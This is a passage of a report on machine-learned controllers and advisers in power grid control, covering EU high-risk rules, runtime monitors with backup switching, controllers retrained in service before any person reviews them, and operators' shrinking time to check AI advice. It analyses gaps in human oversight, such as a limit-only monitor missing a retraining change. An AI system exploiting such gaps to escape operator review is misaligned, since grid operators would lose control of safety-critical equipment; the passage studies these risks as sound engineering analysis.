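A provider can also claim an exemption for a system that falls within a high-risk category. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the provider itself assesses whether the exemption applies, documents the assessment and registers the system in an EU database. Authorities can overrule the assessment, and they can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

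High-risk systems must allow effective human oversight while they are in use. A person can't approve each action of a controller that acts every tenth of a second, so oversight must take another form.

### One controller with goals from several layers

Learned controllers could blur the division between fast and slow layers if a single network handles tasks now split between them. Researchers have built such controllers in simulation. One, described in the previous section, damps oscillations, which fast automatic controls now do, and also keeps lines within their limits, which operators and scheduling programs largely do.

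The load shedding controller of Huang and colleagues shows a milder form of this problem. Its reward weighs low voltage against disconnected customers, which settles in advance how much low voltage justifies a power cut, a decision an operator would make in a slower event. Conventional relay settings contain similar judgements, but an engineer can read them directly, whereas the engineer can only learn how a reward affects a trained network by testing it.

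Separate layers are also easier to test, because engineers can check the fast one alone and then treat it as settled. When one network does both jobs, retraining it for one may change how it does the other. This is a reasonable inference from how networks learn, but the evidence that such controllers work at all comes from simulated grids. Combining goals can also make a controller worse. In tests by Zetto and colleagues, a controller rewarded only for survival did better than one rewarded for several aims, which is a practical reason to keep tasks apart.

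### Retraining without an operator's decision

The microgrid experiment also tested a controller that changes while in service. Each time the monitor switched to the backup, a program retrained the network before the network regained control. The retraining finished on average 0.285 milliseconds after the monitor was ready to switch back, so no person could have reviewed the new version.

When the backup stayed in control long enough, the retrained networks no longer violated the voltage limits from any of the 19 harmful states. With the shortest backup period, some of those states still led to violations. The retrained network for the grid-connected microgrid also reached its target voltage in 60.4 milliseconds instead of 67.5.

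A faster network does no harm here, but it shows that retraining can change the speed that the layer above depends on. In the earlier power station example, a secondary controller with a gain of 0.05 just avoids oscillation when the primary loop has a time constant of 5 seconds. If retraining slowed the primary loop to 20 seconds, the output would overshoot by 16%. A monitor that checks only whether the output is within its limits would not detect the change until the swings reached those limits. With a gain of 0.01, typical of slow secondary control, the same change would cause no overshoot.

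ISO/IEC warns that continuous improvement undermines earlier verification, because the system moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested. It also warns that learning from everyday data can give too much weight to common conditions and too little to the rare, critical ones that protection exists to handle. No accident described in the earlier sections came from retraining, so the danger it poses to the layers remains conjecture. Ordinary software updates are a proven hazard, as the recall of the A320's L104 software shows, but they do leave a version number and a date.

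### Advisers and the speed of approval

Learned programs can also speed up the slow layer by advising operators. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, says such tools can help operators make faster, better-informed decisions at critical moments. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, studied the technology partly because operators face too much data and a growing mental load. NREL, a US government laboratory, calls its eGridGPT project the first research effort to apply large language models to decisions in grid control rooms.

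These projects show that grid organisations want faster advice. They do not show that approval becomes a formality, but it could. Suppose a line can carry an overload for 15 minutes, and an operator needs nine minutes to find a remedy and three to carry it out. An adviser that finds the remedy in one minute leaves her 11 minutes to check it. If the company then uses the time saved to load the line more heavily, to a level it can bear for only five minutes, she has one minute to check the remedy. She still approves every action, but she no longer has time to work out an alternative.

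Operators who rarely work out a remedy themselves may also lose the skill to judge advice, much as Bainbridge warned about manual control. Trainers could measure this with surprise drills by inserting wrong proposals into a simulator session and counting how many the operators reject.

A human approval step does not by itself take an advisory system out of the EU's high-risk class. Cuatrecasas, a Spanish law firm, reports that classification under the draft guidelines depends on the system's intended purpose. However, some advisory systems may fall outside the class because of the exclusion for systems that solely assist users.

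### Fixed interfaces and compression without learning

The opposing view is that a learned controller need not disturb the layers if it takes the place of an existing controller. The microgrid network received the same measurements and produced the same kind of output as the droop controller it could replace, so the operator's targets, the monitor and any relay can stay as they were. In *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum treat the separation of safety from control as a way to keep software manageable, a principle that does not depend on how the control part works.

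Engineers can also give each layer its own monitor. Most runtime assurance prevents immediate physical harm, such as a collision. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies it to slower, high-level commands, with a check on whether each command would still let a vehicle pass its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget.

The control layers in power grids are already moving closer together for reasons unrelated to learning. Fast inverters and feedback optimization narrow the separation between layers, and Kërçi and colleagues propose removing two layers. The oscillation at Hornsea and the voltage cascade in Spain also involved conventional controls.

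So far, this second argument has better evidence, because inverters are changing real grids while most learned controllers remain in simulators. The two developments could still make each other's effects worse. A secondary controller that uses the full speed of inverters depends on an accurate model of the layer beneath it, and retraining a learned controller in that layer could make the model out of date. Fixing the learned controller's inputs and outputs would prevent this only if the interface also specified how fast the controller must respond and engineers tested every new version against that limit.

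An adviser is harder to contain in this way, because its output goes to a person. Engineers can restrict which actions it may propose and simulate each one before the operator sees it. The grid company must still leave the operator enough time to reject a proposal.
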